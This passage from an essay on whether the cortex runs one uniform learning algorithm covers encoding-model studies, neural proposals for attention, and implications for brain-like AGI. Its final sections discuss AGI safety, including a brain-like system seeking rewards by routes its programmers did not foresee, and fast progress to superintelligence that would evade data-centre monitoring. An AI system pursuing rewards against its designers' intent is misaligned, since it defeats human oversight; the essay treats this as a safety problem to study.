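Suppose f squares the total input. A total of 4 then multiplies the change in the synapses by 16, while a total of 1 multiplies it by 1. One strong match has as much influence as 16 weak ones, so the neuron comes to respond most strongly to features that are usually absent but occasionally strong. Examples are a short edge at a particular place in a photograph and a brief pattern confined to a few frequencies in speech.

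Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on photographs. Seven produced edge detectors, and reversing the sign of those seven produced random patterns. The three exceptions were a linear function and two symmetric ones. Among the functions that worked, the choice of function mattered less than network size and the preparation of the images. When the photographs kept some of their simple correlations, small networks learned broad patterns that covered most of a patch.

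Receptive fields rule out some learning rules but leave a large family of possible ones. Each cortical area could use a different one, even if a defender of uniformity counts the whole family as a single rule. The evidence also comes almost entirely from early sensory areas, where a common design was already most plausible.

### How an encoding model works

A layer of a deep network may contain thousands of units, none of which has to correspond to a particular neuron. Researchers therefore usually compare whole layers with the brain by means of an encoding model:

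1. They record brain activity while people or animals see or hear a set of stimuli, and run the same stimuli through the network.
2. For each recorded spot in the brain, they find the weights that best convert the activity of one network layer into the measured response.
3. They use these weights to predict the responses to new stimuli, and correlate the predictions with the measurements.
4. They repeat this for the other layers and note which one predicts each spot best.

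If each row of X holds the layer's activity for one stimulus, and y holds the measured responses, the usual method chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which stops the model from fitting noise.

Suppose a layer has two units, and fitting gives them weights of 2 and 1. Three new images produce activities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the predicted responses are 2, 1 and 3. If the measured responses are 4, 1 and 4, the correlation between predicted and measured responses is 0.87. The encoding model correctly predicts which response is weakest, but it predicts different values for the other two, which are equal. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of stimuli, and the brain data are much noisier.

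### Results for vision, hearing and language

The first striking results came from vision. *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* recounts that the deep layers of networks trained to classify images, not to predict brain activity, explain more than half the variance in the responses of single neurons in high-level visual areas.

In 2018 Alexander Kell and colleagues extended the approach to hearing. They trained a convolutional network to recognise spoken words and musical genres, then used it to predict brain scans of people listening to 165 everyday sounds. The middle layers best predicted responses in primary auditory cortex, and later layers best predicted responses in the areas around it. The best layout they found shared early layers between the two tasks, then split into separate branches for speech and music. The same general kind of network can therefore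 model both visual and auditory cortex if it learns from suitable data.

A larger comparison, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, found that most of the audio networks it tested predicted responses in auditory cortex better than a standard model based on filters for frequency and timing. In most of them, earlier layers best matched primary auditory cortex, and later layers the areas around it. Shuffling the trained weights made the predictions much worse, so the fit depends on what a network has learned, not on its layout alone.

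Transformers show similar patterns for speech. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* tested HuBERT, which learns from unlabelled recordings. Its first transformer layer predicted responses in primary auditory cortex about as well as a set of hand-designed speech features did. Its tenth layer predicted responses in the superior temporal gyrus, an area important for speech, 23% better than those features. But the first layer also beat the features by 40% in the auditory nerve and 76% in the midbrain. Neither is part of the cortex, so a network can predict a structure's responses well without that structure running a cortical algorithm.

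The match between network layers and cortical areas is less clear for language. Studies since 2021 have found that the vectors inside transformers predict activity in language areas, and several reported that deeper layers match higher areas. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (May 2026), Yang, He and colleagues found little sign of this match in depth. They tried to predict activity in 416 brain regions from each layer of BERT, using scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. BERT predicted many of the same regions in all three languages, but most pairs of layers predicted most regions about equally well. The maps of which layer worked best differed between languages and showed no consistent progression from sensory to higher areas. In English, GPT-2 and a larger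 model, Mistral, showed no simple progression either.

Yang and colleagues confirmed that BERT's vectors changed from layer to layer, which rules out identical layers as the reason for the similar scores. FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, predicted brain activity as well as BERT's final layer or slightly better. Context still contributed something, since in 46 regions BERT's final layer had predictive information that its input layer lacked. Yang and colleagues think that much of the match comes from word meanings, which every layer preserves, and that it provides little evidence about the steps by which brains or transformers process a sentence.

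This result also warrants caution. The correlations were small, averaging no more than 0.04 in any large group of regions. BERT received only one sentence of about 15 words at a time, which limits what context could add. Brain scans also measure a response that unfolds over seconds, and some studies with faster recordings have found a progression across layers.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, found the same contrast between vision and language with a different method. They measured which photographs produced similar activity in each brain region, and whether the same photographs produced similar activity in a network. Across 37 transformers, the shallow layers of vision models best matched early visual cortex, and deeper layers best matched areas further forward. Language models, which received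 captions instead of photographs, matched mainly one area at the side of the brain that responds to people and animals, and showed no such progression. A caption already names the objects in a scene, so a language model does not need most of the processing that the visual cortex performs.

If the language areas were visual cortex with different inputs, one might expect both to match the layers of a transformer in the same orderly way. The less orderly match for language is at most weak evidence against uniformity, because the language comparisons also use poorer data and the order of the brain areas is less certain.

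### What a good prediction leaves open

Encoding models can't reliably show which architecture produced the activity they predict, partly because networks with different units can predict the same activity equally well. Suppose one network has units a and b, and another has units that compute a + b and a − b. If a neuron's response is 3a + b, the first network predicts it with weights of 3 and 1. The second predicts it just as well with weights of 2 and 1, because 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b. The penalty on large weights can make a small difference in practice, but the method is designed to ignore how a network divides information among its units. It also doesn't test the steps that produced the information.

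Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, measured how serious this problem is by replacing the brain with networks whose design they knew. They used six image networks, including convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a Vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer. They treated one network as the "brain" and compared how well the others predicted its activity with how well a copy of the same design did, usually with different starting weights. The correct design usually predicted the activity best, but for several layers a different design did better. Some layers of a convolutional network without recurrent connections matched the recurrent network best. A neuroscientist with the same scores from a real brain might have concluded that the brain relied on feedback.

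They also compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers to see whether the scores could at least distinguish attention from convolution. The two groups' scores overlapped in almost every layer. Results improved with natural images. With a second method of comparing activity, they also improved when the researchers could record every unit, but recordings of single neurons in a real cortex cover only a tiny fraction of the cells.

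Networks of very different designs also get similar scores for predicting the responses of real monkey neurons. In three of the four visual areas that Han and colleagues examined, the standard deviation of the scores across designs was less than 0.03. The exception was primary visual cortex, where networks with built-in features of that area did better. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the monkey brain about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. This doesn't show that the monkey's cortex is an AlexNet, so scores of this kind may be able to reveal little more than they already have.

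Newer work supports this concern. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) mapped how well each of seven multimodal models predicted 1,000 regions of the cortex. The maps were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.987, and may largely reflect which regions give clear, repeatable signals. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose wiring the researchers knew exactly. An automated search found models that predicted the fish's neural activity extremely well on standard tests but failed on new kinds of stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. The search recovered the mechanism when the researchers gave it information about the fish's wiring.

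Some comparisons do provide information about network design. *Dynamics Based Neural Encoding with Inter-Intra Region Connectivity* (2024) could partly distinguish networks that process single images from networks that process video. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) found that six convolutional networks with different training objectives all predicted electrical activity best at the same places on the scalp, and concludes that this pattern depends on architecture. The pattern supports that conclusion only if networks with other architectures produce a different pattern. Otherwise, it could show where the electrodes pick up the strongest visual signals.

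A transformer may predict both visual and language cortex well because each area holds information that a transformer trained on similar data also holds. Its success therefore doesn't show that the two areas run the same algorithm. Han and colleagues suggest using stimuli for which the candidate designs predict different responses. For example, distant parts of an image should not interact in the early layers of a network if those layers combine only nearby pixels, but they could in a network with attention.

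### A test of the learning rule

Most encoding models compare what the brain and the network have learned. One recent study tried to compare how they learn, which is more relevant to Byrnes's version of uniformity.

If the visual cortex learned by something like backpropagation, error signals should appear after the ordinary response to an image, first in higher visual areas and then in lower ones. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) calculated the error signals that each image produced in DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. They used these signals, instead of the usual network activity, to predict brain recordings of people looking at the same images.

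As in earlier studies, the network's ordinary activity in shallow layers best predicted early visual areas and peaked earlier, while that in deep layers best predicted areas further along and peaked later. The error signals also predicted brain activity, including some that the ordinary activity did not explain, mostly in higher visual areas. But they did not follow the order that backpropagation predicts. Error signals from deep layers best matched early visual areas, and those from all layers peaked at the same time. Results from seven other vision models, including two convolutional networks, were broadly similar. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms, even if they end up with similar information.

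The test works only if the brain's objective resembles DINOv3's, its error signals show up as measurable activity, and adults keep learning in this way while they look at photographs. If any of these assumptions is false, the cortex could still use something like backpropagation. The result does count against Karpathy's suggestion of convergence, at least for the learning rule. It has little bearing on whether the cortex is uniform, because the cortex could use some other rule throughout and the study covers only vision.

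### Could the brain implement attention?

Some researchers have started from the other end and asked whether neurons could carry out the transformer's central operation.

The most developed link is with the hippocampus, which supports navigation as well as memory. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) trained a modified transformer to predict what it would see next as it moved around a grid. Suppose it starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it then goes west, it should see the cat again, although it has never taken that step. To predict this, it has to learn how steps in different directions combine.

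This transformer calculated a new position code after each step, using a learned matrix for each direction, instead of using fixed codes. It selected memories by comparing only position codes, and retrieved only the observations stored with them. After it was trained on many layouts, some of its position codes resembled the activity of grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal crosses a room.

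Whittington and colleagues then showed that an existing model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, uses almost the same formula. With g as the code for the present location, the codes for past locations as the rows of G, and what was seen at each as the rows of X, the two versions are

Hippocampal model: α g Gᵀ X

Transformer: softmax(g Gᵀ / √d) X

If α is 1, the code for the cat's location is (1, 0) and the dog's is (0, 1), then a current code of (0.8, 0.2) retrieves 0.8 of the cat and 0.2 of the dog. The transformer makes the same comparison and then applies softmax. The equivalence holds when retrieval takes a single step with no nonlinearity and certain learned weightings are constant.

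Whittington and colleagues stress that their claim rests on this mathematical relationship with models of the hippocampus, not on the similarity to grid cells. The result connects two models but does not show that the hippocampus retrieves memories this way. Even if the hippocampus does, that would be weak evidence about the neocortex.

*Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (Granier and Senn, 2025) proposes a circuit in which each area of the neocortex acts as one attention operation, and many areas work in parallel on the same input from the thalamus. In this model, neurons in the upper layers of an area compare a query with a key, and the result controls how strongly neurons in the deeper layers pass on a value. The deep neurons send their output to another part of the thalamus, which adds up the contributions of the different areas.

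Softmax seems hard for neurons to carry out, so Granier and Senn instead divide each score by the total of the scores. Inhibitory neurons are known to do something like this division. In the earlier example, "barked" gave scores of 0, 4 and 2 to "the", "dog" and "barked". Dividing by their total, 6, gives attention weights of 0, 0.67 and 0.33, fairly close to the 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 that softmax gave.

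Experiments support several parts of the attention circuit that Granier and Senn propose. Input to the upper branches of deep-layer neurons multiplies their firing, upper-layer neurons control how strongly deep-layer ones respond, and the thalamus sends the cortex both focused and diffuse connections, which would suit queries and keys. But nobody has shown that these parts work together as attention. Granier and Senn did not test the circuit on a task or compare its predicted output with recordings. They derived the weight changes that training would require and checked the formulas numerically, but left open how synapses would make those changes in full.

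The simple version of the circuit also needs many neurons, because it uses n² small columns of cells to process n tokens at once. The part of mouse cortex that handles the whiskers has 33 larger columns, each with room for about 33 small columns of about 100 neurons. A circuit for 33 tokens would need 33 × 33 × 100, or about 109,000 neurons, which is realistic for such an area. A circuit for 1,000 tokens would need 100 million neurons, about ten times as many as the whole mouse cortex has. The columns would also need nearly identical copies of the same weights. Rearranging the calculation can avoid the growth with n², but Granier and Senn have not worked out a circuit for that.

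This proposal fits cortical uniformity well because every area performs the same operation with different weights. But Granier and Senn assume from the start that the cortex has a common basic structure, so their circuit can't be independent evidence for one. They also say they are not claiming that the brain implements transformers as such.

Giunti and Garavaglia, in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (August 2026), point out that a transformer calculates keys and values from its input, then uses them as weights to process that same input. In effect, some small networks set the connection strengths of others as the transformer reads the text. Giunti and Garavaglia suggest that neurons could do something similar through synapses in which one neuron's output fibre contacts another's and adjusts its signal, or through interactions between neighbouring synapses.

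On this basis, Giunti and Garavaglia state "Conjecture T", which says that if the cortical systems for language use the kind of processing they describe, then a neural architecture relevantly similar to the transformer produces it. They leave testing the conjecture to a second paper. They argue for it partly on the grounds that they know of no other architecture that produces this processing. But they define the processing by analysing the transformer, so other architectures are unlikely to qualify. Weights that depend on the input are also not unique to transformers, since Mamba has something similar. Confirming the conjecture would not show that visual or motor cortex works the same way, because it covers only language areas.

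| Proposal | Derived or simulated | Measured in brains | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittington and colleagues, hippocampus | A near match between two formulas; a trained network with grid-like codes | Grid cells and other spatial cells | Whether the hippocampus retrieves memories by this calculation |
| Granier and Senn, cortex and thalamus | A complete wiring plan for attention; formulas for training it | Several cell properties and connections that the plan uses | Whether they combine to carry out attention |
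| Giunti and Garavaglia, language cortex | A redescription of the transformer as networks that set each other's weights | Synapses that adjust other synapses | Whether language areas use them in this way |

Granier and Senn's proposal would be the easiest to turn into a test of uniformity. Researchers could silence upper-layer neurons in visual, motor and prefrontal cortex and measure whether this scales the responses of deep neurons in the same way in each area. A clear difference between areas would be evidence against the circuit being a common design, while a match would extend the evidence for a shared operation beyond the primary sensory areas.

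## What follows for the design of brain-like AGI

A brain-like AGI would be a general AI that learns and makes decisions by principles similar to the human brain's. Nobody has built one yet, and a designer's estimate of how much is left to discover depends on how they read the evidence about the cortex.

| Reading of the evidence | What a designer could reuse | What a designer would still have to find |
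|---|---|---|
| The cortex runs one algorithm, and deep learning has already matched it | Transformers or their rivals | Mainly more data and computing power |
| Areas share a learning rule much like those engineers use, but have different training signals | Existing architectures and learning rules | The training signals |
| The cortex runs one algorithm unlike any that engineers have | General experience with neural networks | The algorithm, then its settings, wiring and rewards |
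| The cortex contains many specialised circuits | Existing networks for some of the jobs | A design for each part, and a way to connect them |

Uniformity rules out only a cortex made of many specialised circuits, so two people can agree that the cortex is uniform and still disagree completely about what remains to be built.

### Learning and steering

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, all of which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which works from birth. He assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to the Learning Subsystem, which consists of the cortex, the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions) and the cerebellum (at the back of the head, best known for coordinating movement). The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes pain unpleasant and food rewarding, runs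 reflexes, and sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

The Steering Subsystem can change with experience, but only in limited ways. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it wins. Byrnes compares such a circuit to a counter in a computer program. The circuit may have a single adjustable number, and adding a million more would serve no purpose, whereas a learning algorithm usually improves with more of them.

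The Steering Subsystem also does its own sensory processing. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to a second circuit that makes the animal run, so this response does not need the visual cortex.

Byrnes uses an invented bird to show how the two subsystems could work together. The bird's brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for singing one. A learning algorithm could find the right movements by trial and error. The song would then be innate, even though the bird had to learn how to sing it.

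A designer who copied this arrangement would need a learning algorithm and a set of innate rewards. Uniformity would make the learning algorithm much easier to find. Researchers have distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex, and if Byrnes is right, anyone who really understood one of them would already understand most of how the others work. The designer would still have to set each area's hyperparameters, objective and connections. Byrnes expects these details to be complicated but thinks designers could copy many of them from the neuroscience literature. Designers might not need every detail, since some infants recover fully from brain damage and some adults live independently without a cerebellum.

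Byrnes says his case does not depend on uniformity. A trained network is far more complicated than the procedure that trained it, and the same should be true of an adult brain. The designer has to reproduce only the learning procedure, or procedures if the cortex has several. This is a good reason to think the job is smaller than the brain's complexity suggests. But if the cortex has twenty learning algorithms, the designer could still face twenty research problems instead of one.

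Even if the cortex runs one algorithm, finding it may be hard. Seol describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped the game Donkey Kong but not other games. Those transistors carried out general operations that only Donkey Kong happened to need. None of the methods revealed how the chip was organised. Researchers with a full wiring diagram of the cortex might therefore still not find its learning algorithm.

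### Training signals as the missing part

Marblestone thinks the algorithm is the smaller problem. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he writes that modern AI depends on architectures, learning rules and training signals, and that engineers have largely mastered the first two but explored training signals much less. He argues that evolution gave each species many specific signals that train a fairly generic cortex to do what that animal needs. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

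A 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman shows how a system could learn a sophisticated concept from a crude signal. It starts with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The cause is often a hand, so the detector provides rough labels from which the system learns to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so if the system can also find faces, it can then learn to tell where someone is looking. A designer would have to build in only the detectors for these events and for faces.

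Marblestone also cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution put most of its detailed design into the Steering Subsystem, though the cells might serve reflexes and bodily regulation more than teaching. Fruit flies provide more direct evidence. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre, so evolution can evidently attach many training signals to one kind of learning tissue.

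Marblestone and Byrnes agree that steering is important but disagree about how much engineers already know. Byrnes thinks nobody has discovered the cortex's learning algorithm, while Marblestone claims that engineers have mastered learning rules. Marblestone's claim is reasonable as a description of engineering, but the evidence about brains is less favourable. Children learn language from far fewer words than networks do, and Raugel and colleagues found that brain responses did not follow the order that backpropagation predicts. If Marblestone is right anyway, a designer could attach better training signals to existing networks.

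That approach needs a general learning rule but does not require every area to compute the same thing. Evolved training signals would also matter in a cortex of many different circuits, as long as those circuits learn.

### Separate modules

Seol would build a brain-like system out of parts that differ before training begins. Seol's paper, a July 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, proposes five modules:

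- a convolutional network for vision
- a module for hearing that keeps the layout of frequency and time
- a transformer for remembering events and relating them to each other
- a gate, modelled on the basal ganglia, that decides which information or action gets through
- a buffer for working memory

They would communicate through standard interfaces. Seol does not accept a mixture of experts as a substitute, because its experts are copies of one design with different weights. A longer context window would not amount to working memory either, because it lets a transformer consult more of the past but provides no separate mechanism for protecting the few items that matter now from everything else.

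The proposal draws on anatomy and philosophy but includes no experiment showing that the modular system would outperform a uniform one. Its anatomical evidence includes the dense layer 4 of primary visual cortex and the thick layers 5 and 6 of an area that processes motion. Like the earlier examples, these could be different settings of one algorithm. The engineering evidence also counts against separate modules for vision and hearing. Transformers match convolutional networks when data is plentiful, and Perceiver did about as well with raw sound as with a spectrogram. Seol's modules might be more useful to a system that had to learn from limited data.

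Parts of the proposal are compatible with a uniform neocortex because they imitate brain structures outside it. The gate imitates the basal ganglia, and the event memory imitates the hippocampus.

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, is a better-established advocate of built-in structure. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman argue that AI needs something like an infant's early understanding of objects and of other people's goals, which it could use to build causal models from a few examples. Seol's proposal is instead about how a system's parts are laid out, so the modules could all start with random weights and learn from scratch. A designer who built in knowledge of objects would give up learning from scratch, at least in part.

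*Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) emphasises large-scale structure instead. It proposes that the brains of rodents, non-human primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) differ in how they generate and route feedback signals. If so, making a mouse-like system bigger wouldn't make it human-like. Byrnes points out that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, which makes a completely new human design seem unlikely. But he already allows for complicated innate wiring, so different feedback routes could connect areas that all run the same algorithm.

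### Has deep learning already found the algorithm?

People who expect a fairly simple algorithm disagree most sharply about whether engineers already have it. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that they don't. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, enormous jump in an AI's abilities.) He believes the human cortex is proof that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is possible, and that language models lack it.

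Byrnes describes the cortex as roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. Dozens of theories explain what the layers do, but they contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are only toy models. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build a system that could learn to see, talk and run a company. Since nobody can build such a system, he concludes that an important learning algorithm remains undiscovered. For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, he makes the same argument about the whole brain. A single brain design, compact enough to fit in the genome, enabled people to invent farming, science and computers without being modified for any of them.

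Some readers replied that deep learning researchers may have already found the algorithm. Neurons can't run backpropagation in its usual form, so a familiar algorithm might be hard to recognise in the brain. One reader cited Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, as writing that machine learning researchers have figured out much of how the cortex works. The same reader argued that people overlook how simple a transformer is. Its parts are well understood, and an unknown brain algorithm may seem simpler only because nobody has had to fill in the details.

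Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. In its introduction to an interview with him, MIT's Poggio Lab summarises his view that intelligence is prediction, regardless of the material that performs it, and that language models are therefore truly intelligent.

The reader who cited Millidge also noted that transformers, Mamba and modern recurrent networks perform almost equally well, and took this as a sign that most further progress will come from scale. Another reader answered that these designs might share a limit that a different approach would avoid. Byrnes points to an older comparison in which transformers made better use of extra computing than LSTMs did. This shows that a change of algorithm can matter, but not that another improvement of that size remains to be found.

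Another objection is that the failure of brain simulations proves little, because a human brain also needs years of experience and teaching before it can do science. Byrnes granted part of this and reworded his claim to say that a correct theory *could* be turned into a capable simulation. But he doubts that teaching explains much of the gap. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not been exposed to a grammatical language created one together. He expects that a language model trained without any grammatical language would never produce one.

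Brain recordings don't establish that deep learning has found the cortex's algorithm, since networks of very different designs predict the same recordings. Byrnes's argument is also incomplete, because our ignorance of how the cortex learns shows that there is something left to discover, but not that the discovery would beat the methods engineers already have. The best evidence that it would is that children learn from much less language than artificial networks do, though some of that advantage might come from better training signals or from choosing their own experience.

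### The results of 2026

Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had found such a valuable algorithm. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He also pointed to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

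Causal inference is the more useful comparison because it shows that even a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time. The essay's prediction about language models has held up less well. Byrnes expected them to remain research tools, like search engines and programming software, and did not think they would become good enough to act as autonomous researchers.

Results in mathematics from 2026 count against that expectation. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI used an internal model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not been improved for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing, though Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many attempts failed.

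In early 2026 an experienced engineer told Byrnes that a coding agent had finished in half an hour what would once have taken a weekend. Byrnes conceded that he probably would not have guessed language models could do so much. He attributed their success largely to the huge amount of code online and the specialised training data that companies buy. He still expected them to do worse than he would with an unusual programming language that he had spent a year inventing and had never published.

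Byrnes still doubts that language models can build new concepts on top of other new concepts for months or years. People store each new idea in their synapses and can then use it to reach the next. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it has to keep new ideas in its context, the text it is currently processing. Marblestone points out that no current AI learns fully continuously. Companies could train a model on its own discoveries, but Byrnes expects that mistakes would enter the weights and lead to more mistakes.

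Mathematics may partly avoid this problem, because a computer can check a formal proof and reject errors. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, says companies are so interested in mathematics because many people there think general intelligence will come from combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision. Rapid progress where answers are easy to check also fits Marblestone's view that good training signals are the scarce ingredient.

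Whether any of this counts as AGI depends on the definition. Byrnes's test is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

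The AGI Society compared Astra with several proposed tests, including ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Keeping its recent reasoning therefore helped a great deal, at least in short tasks. These scores don't show whether the same method would work for knowledge that accumulates over years.

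In *My AGI safety research* (December 2026), Byrnes still held that human intelligence depends on a "uniform-ish" learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. The year's results leave that possible, but they make it harder to identify language models' limits and weaken the case for his broader doubts about whether the models can do original research. Marblestone concedes that if language models do turn out to be enough for AGI, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

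### Giving a learned system motives

If Byrnes is right about the kind of AGI to expect, its designers will have to choose its goals. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he writes that its source code would contain a slot for a reward function, and that nobody knows what to put there to make the system care about people. Leaving it empty would not help. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

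The difficulty comes from learning from scratch. A programmer might want to reward the system for acting ethically, but the code can't refer directly to a concept the system has not yet learned. Once learned, the concept lies somewhere among millions of unlabelled patterns. The same problem arises in brains, because the genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent "friend" or "admired scientist".

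Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, using whatever patterns are active in the Learning Subsystem. Suppose the hypothalamus produces a signal of 1 when a baby is being tickled and 0 otherwise. An assessor receives two learned patterns, one for playful company and one for the kitchen. It starts with weights of 0, and after each event it changes the weight of every active pattern by half the prediction error:

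| Event | Prediction | Signal | Weight for company afterwards | Weight for kitchen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickled by playful company in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In the kitchen alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tickled by playful company elsewhere | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The assessor learns to use playful company as a cue without being given a label for it. Later, a joke that activates similar patterns can raise the assessor's prediction, and the Steering Subsystem can respond with laughter even though nobody is being tickled. Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of these circuits. Marblestone acknowledges that neither the biology nor the algorithm is fully worked out, and that a method that steers people might fail to steer a superintelligence.

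One alternative is to inspect the trained system and find the right concept inside it. Byrnes supports such research but doubts that it would be enough. There could be millions of entries to interpret, the system would keep changing as it learned, and a company that paused to inspect it might fall behind one that didn't. He also doubts that designers could rely on what makes today's chatbots fairly obedient. In his view, chatbots get most of their abilities from imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like system would pursue rewards and look for ways to obtain them that its programmers had not anticipated.

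None of this depends on the cortex being uniform. A cortex with 50,000 learning algorithms would still learn many unlabelled concepts. Seol's design would have the same problem, because designers who know which module handles vision still don't know which of its patterns represents a person in pain. The problem would shrink if designers could build in some concepts, as Tenenbaum's approach suggests. They could then attach a reward to a built-in concept of a person, though probably not to one as abstract as justice.

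### Rapid progress by a small group

Byrnes's other main worry is how quickly brain-like AI could become superintelligent. He guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, researchers will need between zero and 30 person-years of further work, and at most about two calendar years, to reach superintelligence. Training might take a couple of weeks on something like one gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of people or groups could then afford to train such a system, so governments would gain little by monitoring large data centres. He therefore wants researchers to solve the safety problem while brain-like AI still looks unimportant, and wishes that people would stop trying to work out the brain's learning algorithm until there is much more progress on safety.

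Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without copying human play. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more. Critics reply that a simple idea can still be slow to develop. One suggests that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet engineers needed years to turn that core into current systems. Byrnes answers that much of that effort went into data and computing on a scale that a brain-like system wouldn't need.

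Uniformity matters much more to this forecast than to the problem of motives. If one algorithm serves vision, language and planning, a group that gets it working for one could soon have all three. If each needs its own circuit, progress is more likely to come in stages, and useful partial systems would give the world some warning. Byrnes's argument from the whole brain doesn't remove this difference, because a small genome can encode a dozen or more variants of a circuit. The tiny computing requirement is a separate assumption about efficiency, because a uniform cortex could need a great deal of computation.

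Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, while admitting that it could come sooner or later than that. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the wait from a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, by which something that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T. In its usual form, the chance that no successor appears within the next s years is

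T / (T + s)

Transformers are nine years old, so the chance that something equally revolutionary appears within three years is 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which the post dates to 16 years ago, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years. So someone who thinks AGI needs another major discovery has no strong reason to assume AGI is decades away. But the calculation uses no information about brains or current research, so it can't show that a cortical algorithm is close.
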